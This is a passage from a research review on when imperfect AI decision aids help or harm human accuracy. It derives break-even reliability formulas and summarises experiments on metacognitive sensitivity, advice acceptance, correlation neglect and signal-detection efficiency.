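In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this matters. They had 110 people watch three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and choose the most common colour. Each participant worked with one of five AIs. In each of 100 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, had a chance to change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. The researchers measured each AI's metacognitive sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative and 1 means confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

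| AI accuracy | Metacognitive sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The least accurate AI was slightly worse at the task than the people it advised, but it raised their accuracy from 0.57 to 0.78. People did significantly better with it than with any of the three more accurate AIs whose confidence was less informative.

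The reason is that its users could tell when to ignore it. If confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly, a person could adopt every right answer from the AI and fall back on their own judgment for the rest. Assuming that people are equally accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, their joint accuracy would be:

r + (1 − r) × h = 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 ≈ 0.81

When confidence is uninformative, someone less accurate than the AI can do little better than always follow it, which would give 0.66. Participants who had that AI reached 0.67.

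An AI that is right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence almost always distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, is probably rare. Li and Steyvers tested 102 versions of open language models on reading comprehension and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity, so the less accurate models usually had less informative confidence. The dot task also had four possible answers, so 55% is a better score than it would be on a yes-or-no task.

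People outside the laboratory may also use an AI's confidence less well, since they rarely learn the right answer after every decision. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that high AI confidence can increase people's trust even when the AI is wrong. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report a fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, but put less effort into their own judgment when the AI was confident.

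## How the break-even point follows from human accuracy and the use of advice

An aid's errors do harm only if they change someone's decision. The break-even reliability therefore depends on how accurate people already are and on which advice they accept. Two extreme cases are a user who makes perfect use of an aid and a user who always does what it recommends.

### Why extra information cannot harm an ideal user

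An ideal user knows how accurate both they and the aid are, and weights their answers accordingly. Suppose this person is right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and the aid is right 60% of the time, with errors independent of the person's. When the two disagree, the odds that the person is right are (0.75 × 0.40) to (0.25 × 0.60), or 2 to 1. The ideal user therefore keeps their own answer, and the aid leaves their accuracy unchanged at 75%.

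An aid that is less accurate overall than its user can still help if the user can tell which cases they find harder. Suppose someone is right on 90% of the easy half of the cases and 60% of the hard half, and can tell which is which. Their overall accuracy is 75%. If an aid is right 70% of the time on both halves and they follow it only on the hard half, their accuracy rises to 80%. Even an aid that is right only 30% of the time would be useful to someone who knew this, because they could pick the opposite answer.

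The mathematician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967: a rational person who looks at free evidence before deciding can never expect to do worse than by ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. With the evidence, the person can choose a different action for each possible result, or the same action every time, which is all they could do without it. Their best plan with the evidence is therefore at least as good as their best plan without it.

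So an ideal user has no break-even reliability. If people do worse with an aid, either they are using it imperfectly or consulting it takes time or attention away from the task.

Being an ideal user takes more knowledge than most people have. Suppose a doctor and an AI each put the probability that a tumour is malignant at 70%, and both are well calibrated, so about 70% of the tumours that each rates at 70% are malignant. If benign and malignant tumours are equally common and the two have used independent evidence, the combined probability is about 84%. If both have relied on the same feature of the scan, it is still 70%. The doctor can't tell from their separate track records which figure is correct.

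*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this problem. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated forecasts into a yes-or-no answer will do worse than the less accurate forecaster in some situations, unless it essentially always defers to the same forecaster. The main exception is deferring to a calibrated forecaster who is certain, which is always safe. To do better, people need to know something about how the two sets of errors are related.

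### When checking costs effort

Good's result also assumes that evidence is free. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a rational user who receives an AI's advice and then decides how much further information to pay for. In one example, 10% of patients have a severe illness, 30% a mild one, and 60% a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 3 points to the first group, 1 to the second and −3 to the third.

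Without the AI, the doctor orders some diagnostic tests. The resulting decisions are worth 0.36 points per patient, or 0.12 after subtracting the cost of the tests. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, but testing the others is no longer worth the cost, so the doctor neither tests nor treats them. The decisions are now worth only 0.30 points per patient, because patients with the mild illness go untreated. The doctor is still better off overall, because there are no test costs to subtract.

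The AI in this example is never wrong, so inaccuracy can't have caused the harm. Chen and colleagues prove that such a loss can happen when there are three or more possible states of the world, but not when there are only two, as in a yes-or-no question. They also show that whenever such harmful advice exists, there is some way of making advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. So even a rational user can have something like a break-even point once checking takes effort.

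### The blind follower

Someone who always follows the aid is exactly as accurate as the aid. Their break-even reliability is therefore their own unaided accuracy:

r* = h

A threshold of 70% would be correct for this user if they were right 70% of the time on their own. A specialist who is right 95% of the time alone would need an aid that is right at least 95% of the time.

Following the aid less often doesn't change the break-even point. If someone tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the aid, and follows it on heads, their accuracy is halfway between h and r, which is above h only if r is. They gain or lose half as much as someone who always follows the aid. To benefit from an aid less accurate than themselves, people have to accept its good advice more readily than its bad advice.

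### A formula for users in between

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give an equation that covers these intermediate cases. They use it to compare AI advice with another way of combining human and AI judgments, but it also gives a break-even point. In this report's notation, a is the share of disagreements in which people switch to the aid's answer when the aid is right, and b is the share in which they switch when it is wrong. Joint performance is then:

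h × r + h × (1 − r) × (1 − b) + (1 − h) × r × a

The first term covers cases that the person and the aid both get right. In the second, the person is right, the aid is wrong, and the person rejects its advice. In the third, the person is wrong, the aid is right, and the person accepts its advice.

The equation rests on three assumptions:

- There are two possible answers.
- The person's errors and the aid's errors are independent.
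- People never change their answer when the aid agrees with them.

Subtracting the person's unaided accuracy, h, leaves the change that the aid makes:

(1 − h) × r × a − h × (1 − r) × b

The first part is the errors the aid corrects, and the second is the right answers it talks people out of. The aid breaks even when the two are equal, which gives:

r* ÷ (1 − r*) = [h ÷ (1 − h)] × (b ÷ a)

At the break-even point, the odds that the aid is right equal the odds that the person is right, multiplied by how likely the person is to accept bad advice relative to good advice. Someone who always follows the aid has a = b = 1, so the last factor is 1 and r* again equals h.

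Berger and colleagues estimated both rates from ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, and spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. On average, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The table uses these rates and, for comparison, three invented sets of rates. Unless otherwise stated, the break-even figures here and in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations, not results from the papers.

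| Unaided accuracy (h) | r* if people accept good and bad advice equally (a = b) | r* at the measured rates (a = 0.34, b = 0.20) | r* if people judge advice better (a = 0.60, b = 0.20) | r* if people accept bad advice more often (a = 0.20, b = 0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

At the measured rates, the break-even reliability ranges from below 50% to 84%, depending only on how accurate people are without help. It is 70% for people who are right about 80% of the time on their own. Differences in unaided accuracy may partly explain why experiments with equally reliable aids disagree so much.

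The formula also gives the size of the effect near the break-even point. For someone who is right 75% of the time alone, an aid that is 80% reliable raises accuracy by 3.8 percentage points at the measured rates, and one that is 50% reliable lowers it by 3.3 points. Each ten-point increase in reliability adds only about 2.4 points of accuracy, because people reject most of the advice they disagree with. A small experiment could easily miss effects of that size.

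In Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment, novices who were right 88.3% of the time alone did worse with an aid that was 85% reliable. With the acceptance rates that Berger and colleagues measured, the break-even reliability for these novices would be about 82%, so the aid should have helped slightly. Since it didn't, the formula implies that they accepted wrong advice more than three quarters as readily as right advice (b/a > 0.75).

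### How well the assumptions hold

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an aid can disagree and both be wrong. Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy, so the formula still works if researchers measure b only on cases where the person started with the right answer.

People sometimes change an answer that the aid supports, or change one for reasons unrelated to the aid. In the colonoscopy study, doctors gave their unaided and aided answers at least two weeks apart, and some would surely have changed their minds in that time even without the aid. Such changes can inflate both acceptance rates.

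In Berger and colleagues' data, human and AI errors were not independent, and cases that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. Across their datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, while the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%. People were therefore right on about 73% of the cases the AI got right, but only 57% of the cases it got wrong.

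Assuming that errors are independent changes the break-even point only slightly in these data. Overall, people working alone were correct about 69% of the time, which gives an r* of 0.57 if errors are independent and 0.55 with the actual pattern of disagreement.

### A shortcut from gains and losses

Anyone who has measured people's accuracy with and without an aid can skip the acceptance rates. Let G be the gain in accuracy on cases where the aid is right, and L the loss on cases where it is wrong. The overall benefit is r × G − (1 − r) × L, which is zero when:

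r* = L ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from a wrong answer (L) equals the gain from a right one (G), the aid has to be right half the time to break even. If the loss is three times the gain, it has to be right three quarters of the time. This version of the formula does not assume independent errors or only two answers. Under the longer formula's assumptions, G is (1 − h) × a and L is h × b.

Berger and colleagues don't report G and L directly, but both can be estimated from their results. They compared advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was right, this procedure beat unaided people by 15.9 points and people with advice by 10.4, so advice must have raised accuracy by about 5.5 points. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 17.2 points worse than unaided people and 11.9 points worse than people with advice,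 so advice must have lowered accuracy by about 5.3 points.

With these figures, r* is 5.3 ÷ 10.8, or 0.49. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, its advice helped by about 3 points on average.

The two routes to r* agree reasonably well, but the acceptance rates imply a gain of about 9 points and a loss of about 11, roughly twice the estimates above. One possible reason is that four of the ten datasets compared separate groups of people with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched. They set the acceptance rate to zero where a group appeared to move away from the AI's answer, so the acceptance rates leave out effects in that direction, while the accuracy figures still include them.

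A break-even reliability near one half is an average over very different tasks, so it should not replace 70% as a new rule. Unaided people were right 51% of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were fake and 88% of the time when judging whether book reviews were positive or negative. If people accepted advice at the average rates in both tasks, r* would be 0.38 for the hotel reviews and 0.81 for the book reviews. But acceptance rates also varied widely across datasets.

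### Acceptance rates can change with the aid

The formula is least trustworthy for predicting what would happen with a much better or worse aid, because it treats a and b as fixed. People may start rejecting more advice when they notice more errors, and may stop checking when they rarely see one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two reasons why people do worse than a rational user. They may follow the aid too often or too rarely overall, or they may not distinguish cases well enough to know when to follow it. Berger and colleagues make a similar distinction using signal detection theory, where accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The measure d′ then shows how well people tell right advice from wrong. The average hit rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 20% correspond to a d′ of only 0.43.

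Suppose people's general readiness to accept advice changes but their d′ stays at 0.43. For someone who is right 75% of the time alone, the break-even point moves as follows:

| Readiness to accept advice | a | b | r* | Benefit from a 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 3 points |
| As measured | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 6 points |
| Neutral | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 10 points |
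| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 15 points |

Caution lowers the break-even point, because people who change their minds only when advice seems very convincing reject a larger share of bad advice than of good advice. But they also benefit much less from a good aid, so a low break-even reliability is not a sign that people are using an aid well.

Better discrimination lowers the break-even point without that cost. An aid can make discrimination easier by reporting informative confidence, as Li and Steyvers found.

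Until experiments show how people doing a given task adjust to better and worse aids, an r* calculated from one aid's acceptance rates is little more than a reasonable guess for aids of similar quality.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula describes how often people accept bad advice, but not why. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer one explanation, which starts from the evidence that people and aids have in common. They first prove a general identity:

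benefit of the aid = marginal value of its information − penalty for misuse

The marginal value, which is never negative, is how much an ideal user would gain by adding the aid's information to what they already have. The penalty measures how far the person's actual decisions are from the ideal user's. People do worse with the aid whenever the penalty is larger than the marginal value. This relationship applies to squared error and some other measures of loss, but not directly to the share of answers that are right.

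An aid's marginal value can be very different from its value when used alone. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If only one of them is used, a flag means a 6.5% probability of disease, which is probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same person and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%, which can be enough to decide on treatment. By contrast, an AI that summarises an X-ray an expert has already read adds almost nothing, however accurate it is.

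Amin and colleagues measure this redundancy with information overlap, written λ (lambda). They treat evidence as a collection of separate cues. Overlap is the share of the aid's cues that the person already has:

λ = cues that both have ÷ all the aid's cues

People may treat two sources as independent when they share evidence, an error called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray may count the shadow twice by feeling much surer when an AI agrees, even if the AI's answer is based on the same shadow.

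In the model, a person estimates a quantity, such as how high a river will rise, and the loss is the squared error. The strength of evidence is its precision, which is one divided by its variance, so less noisy evidence has higher precision. A person with correlation neglect does better with the aid only if the aid's precision is above:

(τ0 + τH) × (2λ − 1)

Here τ0 (tau-zero) is the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, such as the river's usual height at that time of year, and τH is the precision of the person's own evidence about the case. The threshold therefore rises as the person knows more and as they already have more of the aid's evidence.

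Amin and colleagues illustrate the model with both precisions set to 1. At an overlap of 0.67, the threshold is 2 × 0.34, or 0.68. At an overlap of 0.45, it is 2 × (−0.10), or −0.20. Precision can't be negative, so every aid helps at this overlap.

The 0.68 is a precision, unrelated to the 70% figure. It means the aid's evidence must be about two thirds as strong as the person's own.

An aid with a precision of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.67 falls below that threshold. It would reduce an ideal user's expected squared error from 0.500 to 0.491, a marginal value of 0.009. The penalty for double counting is 0.020, more than twice the marginal value, so the person's expected error rises to 0.511.

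A cue of average quality should count once. If the person doesn't have the cue, a weak aid that supplies it raises the count from zero to one, which is right. If the person already has it, the aid raises the count from one to two, which is as far off as zero. Each repeated cue therefore does as much harm as each new cue does good, so a weak aid does harm on balance only if more than half of its cues are repeats.

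Stronger aids can repeat more of what the person already knows and still help. As an aid covers more of the person's cues, more of those cues are counted twice, and if all the evidence is counted twice, its relative weights stay the same. An aid with many cues also brings more new ones. But when overlap is very high, the aid adds too little new information to help. With both precisions set to 1, no aid that fits the model can help once overlap exceeds about 0.81.

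A more capable AI doesn't necessarily have less overlap with the cues people already have. If each new version draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share people already have stays about the same. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training decision aids to predict what people miss.

### Measured overlap and trust

The model assumes that people give the aid's evidence its full weight, which they often do not. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, from the same research group, add a trust weight, β (beta). It is 1 when people give the AI's evidence full weight, and less when they discount it. They also switch from estimating a quantity to choosing between two equally likely answers. In this version, a weak aid harms people with correlation neglect only if:

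λ > 1 − β ÷ 2

The cutoff is again one half when people fully trust the aid, and 0.75 when they give its advice half the proper weight. Distrust protects people from double counting but also limits what they gain from a good aid.

Because this version concerns right and wrong answers, its threshold can be converted into a reliability, r*. For someone who is right 75% of the time without help and gives the AI full weight, r* is about 0.65 at an overlap of 0.67 and 0.73 at an overlap of 0.90. With complete overlap it is 0.75, the same as for a blind follower.

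Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap and the trust weight from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw the response of one of two AI models and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Overlap was only 0.07 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.13 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The trust weight was about 0.29, so even a weak AI would have done harm only at an overlap above 0.86. The researchers could also rule out complete correlation neglect, but they could not determine how aware people were of the overlap.

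Workers treated the two AIs' evidence nearly the same way, although GPT-4o was right 88% of the time and Llama 79%. This gives some support for using acceptance rates measured with one aid to estimate those for another. But both AIs were much more accurate than the workers, and each worker saw only one of them, so the experiment couldn't show how people respond when an aid becomes less accurate than they are.

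Double counting can't explain much in an experiment with so little overlap. It may matter more where people and AIs examine the same material. Overlap varied even within ChatBench, where it was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggest applying their method to radiologists, who read the same X-rays as the AI that advises them.

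## How people combine their own judgment with an aid's

The acceptance rates a and b measure how often people accepted the aid's advice, but not how they decided whether to accept it. In other studies, researchers calculate the sensitivity (d′) that a person and an aid would reach together under each strategy people might use, then check which prediction is closest to the sensitivity people achieve with the aid.

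Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a very simple task to study how people combine their own judgment with an aid's. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in squares of randomly placed dots. The more common colour made up only about 52% of the dots. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that named a colour before the image appeared. The aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3. Participants knew the aid's accuracy, learned after every image whether they had been right, and had no other task.

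### Seven strategies compared

Suppose someone with a d′ of 2, roughly the participants' average without the aid, uses this aid. Alone, this person is right 84% of the time.

The most efficient strategy is optimal weighting. The person and the aid each judge how strongly the image looks orange rather than blue, and the person averages the two judgments, giving more weight to the more sensitive source. If their errors are independent, the result is:

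joint d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²) = √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.61

Uniform weighting is the same strategy with equal weights. It gives (2 + 3) ÷ √2, or about 3.54, so using the wrong weights makes very little difference here.

Both strategies need an aid that reports the strength of its evidence. If the aid only names a colour, the best a person can do is adjust their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before answering "orange". In this contingent criterion strategy, they should accept weaker evidence of orange when the aid answers orange and require stronger evidence when it answers blue. The criterion should move further for a more reliable aid, and with ideal adjustments the joint d′ is 3.27.

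*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a more recent experiment, gives the full formula and a shortcut from Meyer and Kuchar:

joint d′ ≈ √(person's d′² + aid's d′² − 0.3 × person's d′ × aid's d′)

The shortcut gives 3.35 in this example. It comes out slightly higher because it assumes that designers have set the aid's own cutoff to suit its user.

The other four strategies use only the two final answers. Under the "either" rule, the pair answers "orange" unless both choose blue. Under "best decides", the more sensitive of the two makes every decision, so here the person always copies the aid. The last two strategies settle disagreements at random. With probability matching, the person sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements, because the aid is right 93% of the time. With a coin flip, the person sides with the aid in half of them.

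The last column of the table shows how far each model's prediction was above or below what participants achieved, with all three experiments pooled.

| Strategy | Predicted joint d′ for the example | Prediction minus participants' actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, ideal moves | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Either | 3.09 | 0.46 |
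| Best decides | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.90 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | −0.27 |

### People did worse than the aid alone

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average and their accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but they would have been right 93% of the time if they had copied its every answer. Five of the seven models clearly predicted better performance than participants achieved. Probability matching came closest to their actual performance, and only the coin-flip model predicted worse performance than theirs.

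Participants probably weren't matching probabilities, though. Their answers depended much less on which colour the aid named than they would have if participants had sided with the aid in 93% of disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley estimated the criteria directly and found that participants moved them in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have (0.54 and 0.60, where the ideal was 1.19).

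A second account, in which each person sides with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, fitted the data equally well. That share varies across people from almost none to almost all. Under the first account, people move their criterion and override the aid mostly when their own impression is strong, whereas under the second their confidence makes no difference. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first because they found it unlikely that people would have no common tendency. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, later found that a mixture fitted best, with people moving their criterion too little on most trials and deferring to the aid on some.

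In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants did no better with the numbers than without them. This seems to conflict with Li and Steyvers's finding that people gain a lot from an AI with informative confidence, but differences between the experiments might explain it. Unlike Li and Steyvers's participants, Bartlett and McCarley's saw the aid's answer before forming their own, and its number was on an unfamiliar scale. They also had less to gain from the numbers, which for the person in the example could raise the best possible d′ only from 3.27 to 3.61. The scale is probably not the whole explanation, since Bartlett and McCarley displayed the aid's confidence in other ways in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, and people still used it no more efficiently.

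Incentives didn't help much either. Participants in the third experiment won five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one, but they improved about as much as those in the first. People can combine judgments better than this, since McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people working together were substantially more efficient than people working with an aid.

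### X-ray images and faces

People seem to use aids worse in more realistic tasks than they do when counting coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images of bags for a knife, again with a 93% reliable aid. The experimenters varied whether the aid's answer came before or after the image, how certain people could be about what the target looked like, and how many bags contained one. None of these changes made much difference. Performance was closest to the coin-flip model, the least efficient one they considered.

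People also often have the final say over a good machine when matching faces. A border officer, for example, may have to decide whether a traveller is the person in a passport photograph. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments on face matching with a decision aid in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) compared the results with the combination models in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*. People's performance was again closest to that of the least efficient models.

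*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports figures for 101 of the participants, who judged 75.8% of the pairs correctly on their own. With advice from a system that was right on 82 of 84 pairs (97.6%), they reached 85.0%. If they had flipped a coin on each pair to choose between their own answer and the system's, they would have averaged 86.7%. The advice closed 42% of the gap between their accuracy and the system's, compared with about 65% in the dot experiments. They overruled many of the system's right answers and accepted some of its wrong ones.

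These gains are still large. Most workplaces would welcome a nine-point improvement, and an employer who can't legally remove the officer may reasonably be happy with it. But participants could have gained another 12 or 13 points by agreeing with the system every time.

Trust explains only a small part of the differences in how much people improved with the system. Participants who said they would choose the computer over a human partner next time had gained 12.9 points, and those who preferred a human had gained 5.6. However, they answered after the task, so a good experience with the system may have produced the preference. Carragher and colleagues also asked participants to estimate their own accuracy and the system's. Those who rated the system further above themselves tended to improve more, but the correlation was only 0.23, so these beliefs accounted for about 5% of the variation in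 improvement.

In a second experiment, with 160 people and a 95% accurate system, the researchers measured trust both before and after the task. People who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, again gained more from using it. But even those who said they trusted it did worse on average than the system alone. A person can trust an aid and still overrule it when two faces look different to them, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for measuring how people use the advice. A few participants reached 100% with the system's help, so they must have corrected all its errors and accepted all its right answers.

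In a small experiment reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched bags with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. With plain "Danger" or "Safe" messages, the students' sensitivity (d′) was higher than the aid's own by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. When the 90% reliable aid also graded its confidence, their d′ fell to 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56.

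Each of Zhou's groups had only six people, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, assuming he had misunderstood the task or ignored the instructions. In the other experiments, scoring below a good aid was normal, so this exclusion makes the remaining group look better than it should. Zhou also didn't test anyone without an aid, so although the 70% gain at the lowest reliability shows that people added a lot to a weak aid, they might have done as well or better alone.

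### How often people follow an aid without checking

Most of these experiments tested an aid at only one level of reliability, so they can't show whether people depend less on worse aids. Schuler and Yang (2022), in *Human operators’ blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, examined this question across eight studies in which people could follow an aid blindly (without checking the raw information). On average, people blindly followed 45% of alerts and 64% of silences. These averages depend heavily on which aids the researchers tested, and individual results for alerts ranged from 0% to 98%.

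People followed alerts about eight percentage points more often for every ten-point increase in the share of alerts that were true, and relied on silence about nine points more often for every ten-point increase in the share of silences that were correct. Schuler's later analysis of 22 studies found similar increases, about seven points for alerts and nine for silences.

People follow an aid more often as its quality improves, but this gradual adjustment is inefficient for someone who has no way of checking whether an alert is true. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, this person should follow every alert when more than half are true and ignore every alert when fewer than half are. Suppose 80% of alerts are true and the person follows a random 80% of them. They will respond correctly to 68% of the alerts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if they followed them all.

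Some individuals may behave more sensibly than the average suggests. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alerts were true. When participants couldn't check the raw data, most either followed at least 90% of alerts or ignored at least 90%, and those who ignored nearly all of them did so only when half the alerts or fewer were true. If each person switched from ignoring alerts to following them at a slightly different level of reliability, the group's average response rate would rise smoothly even if nobody was matching probabilities.

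People had a second task in every study Schuler and Yang analyzed. Busy people have a good reason to follow an aid without checking it, so the percentages probably don't apply to people who can give one task their full attention.

### What happens when the aid is poor

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) had participants perform a single detection task without an aid or with one that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not. The irony is that people came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid, but fell far short of the best possible with the 96% aid.

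The table shows the accuracy the contingent criterion model predicts for someone who is right 84.1% of the time alone and uses an aid that answers only yes or no. It assumes that signals are present half the time and that the aid's misses and false alarms are equally common.

| Aid's reliability | Person ignores the aid | Moves criterion half as far as ideal | Moves criterion the ideal distance | Flips a coin in disagreements |
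|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 90.1% |

Someone like this could gain at most half a percentage point from the 60% aid, so ignoring it completely is almost ideal. Ignoring the 96% aid would lose them more than 12 points. The same reluctance to use aids therefore does much more harm when the aid is good.

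The table also suggests that the 60% aid failed to help people but did them little or no harm. An ideal user never loses by having an aid, so people who came close to the best possible performance can't have lost much. This result counts against the coin flip as a general description of how people use aids. If people had flipped coins, the person in the table would have lost 12 points with the 60% aid, a loss that would be easy to see.

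*Leaving money on the table* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 127 people that varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible level, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People most need to rely on the aid in these conditions, but they didn't increase their reliance enough.

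### A threshold for people with only one task

Under the contingent criterion model, underusing an aid can't make an unbiased person less accurate. People's tendency to underuse aids therefore protects them from bad ones, although it also wastes much of a good aid's value. Accuracy improves as the person moves their criterion towards its ideal position, and it doesn't drop back to the unaided level until they have moved it at least twice as far as they should. Even then, an aid that is more accurate than the person can't harm them, because at worst they end up copying it.

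A break-even point appears if people fail to adjust to the aid they have. If the person in the table always moved their criterion by the amount Bartlett and McCarley measured with the 93% aid, that person would break even with an aid that is about 64% reliable. This is within the range Wickens and Dixon gave for their 70% figure, though it would be different for a more or less accurate person. A 60% reliable aid would lower this person's accuracy by only about one percentage point, which few experiments could detect.

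In Rein and colleagues' analysis, the much larger losses at 60% reliability came from an experiment in which people also had a joystick task. The evidence for a harmful threshold near 70% is weak when people have only one task and get feedback on their performance.

An imperfect aid can lower accuracy even when people have only one task. In Rieger and colleagues' study, novices only had to search bags, but an 85% reliable aid lowered their accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%. If they had flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid, their accuracy would have been 86.7%. One close match doesn't prove that they deferred at random, but it fits the knife-search experiments, where people also came closest to a coin flip. If people do defer this way when searching X-ray images, the aid's break-even reliability equals their unaided accuracy, which for a good screener could be well above 70%.

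## How task difficulty and expertise move the break-even point

The more accurate people are without an aid, the more reliable the aid must be to help them, so a good screener needs a better aid than a novice does. A harder task should lower the break-even point, because people make more mistakes for the aid to correct. But difficulty also makes it harder to recognise bad advice, and the cases that are hard for people are often hard for the aid too.

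### How much the break-even point should move

Under the contingent criterion model, someone who is right 84% of the time without help breaks even with an aid that is about 64% reliable. The table extends that calculation to an easier and a harder task, assuming that people always move their criterion by the same amount. The last column shows the result if people judged advice equally well at every level of difficulty, with b ÷ a fixed at its value for the middle row.

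| Unaided accuracy (h) | Accept right advice (a) | Accept wrong advice (b) | r* | r* if b ÷ a stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (easy task) | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 84% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 69% (hard task) | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Unaided accuracy is 24 points lower on the hard task than on the easy one, but the break-even point is only 13 points lower. People doing the hard task have weaker impressions of their own, so wrong advice sways them more often.

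The real shift may be larger, because people sometimes defer to an aid outright, as Tikhomirov and colleagues found. Their participants judged whether numerical readings came from a signal or from noise, and the task was easier for one group because the average readings for signals and noise were further apart. If the people in the table always deferred, their break-even point would fall with their unaided accuracy, from 93% to 69%.

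A lower break-even point doesn't help if the aid's reliability falls faster. For example, an aid that is 75% reliable on the middle task in the table is 11 points above break-even, but if it is only 55% reliable on the hard task, it is 2 points below break-even there.

### Do people follow an aid more when a problem is hard?

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) expected people to depend more on an aid when problems were harder. In their experiment, psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid another ship. An aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The students knew the aid could be wrong and saw a score after each trial.

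The researchers did not analyse difficulty in the first experiment, in which 87.5% of the aid's turn advice was right. They did in a second experiment with 56 students, in which 75% of the turn advice was right. A problem counted as harder if the ships would pass closer together without any action, because it was then less obvious which way to turn. The researchers made the aid err more often on harder problems, as a real system probably would.

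| Difficulty | Turn advice that was right | How often students followed it | Average distance between ships at closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 9 | 80.6% | 50.3 pixels |
| Medium | 8 of 11 | 73.4% | 47.4 pixels |
| Hard | 7 of 12 | 64.3% | 45.9 pixels |

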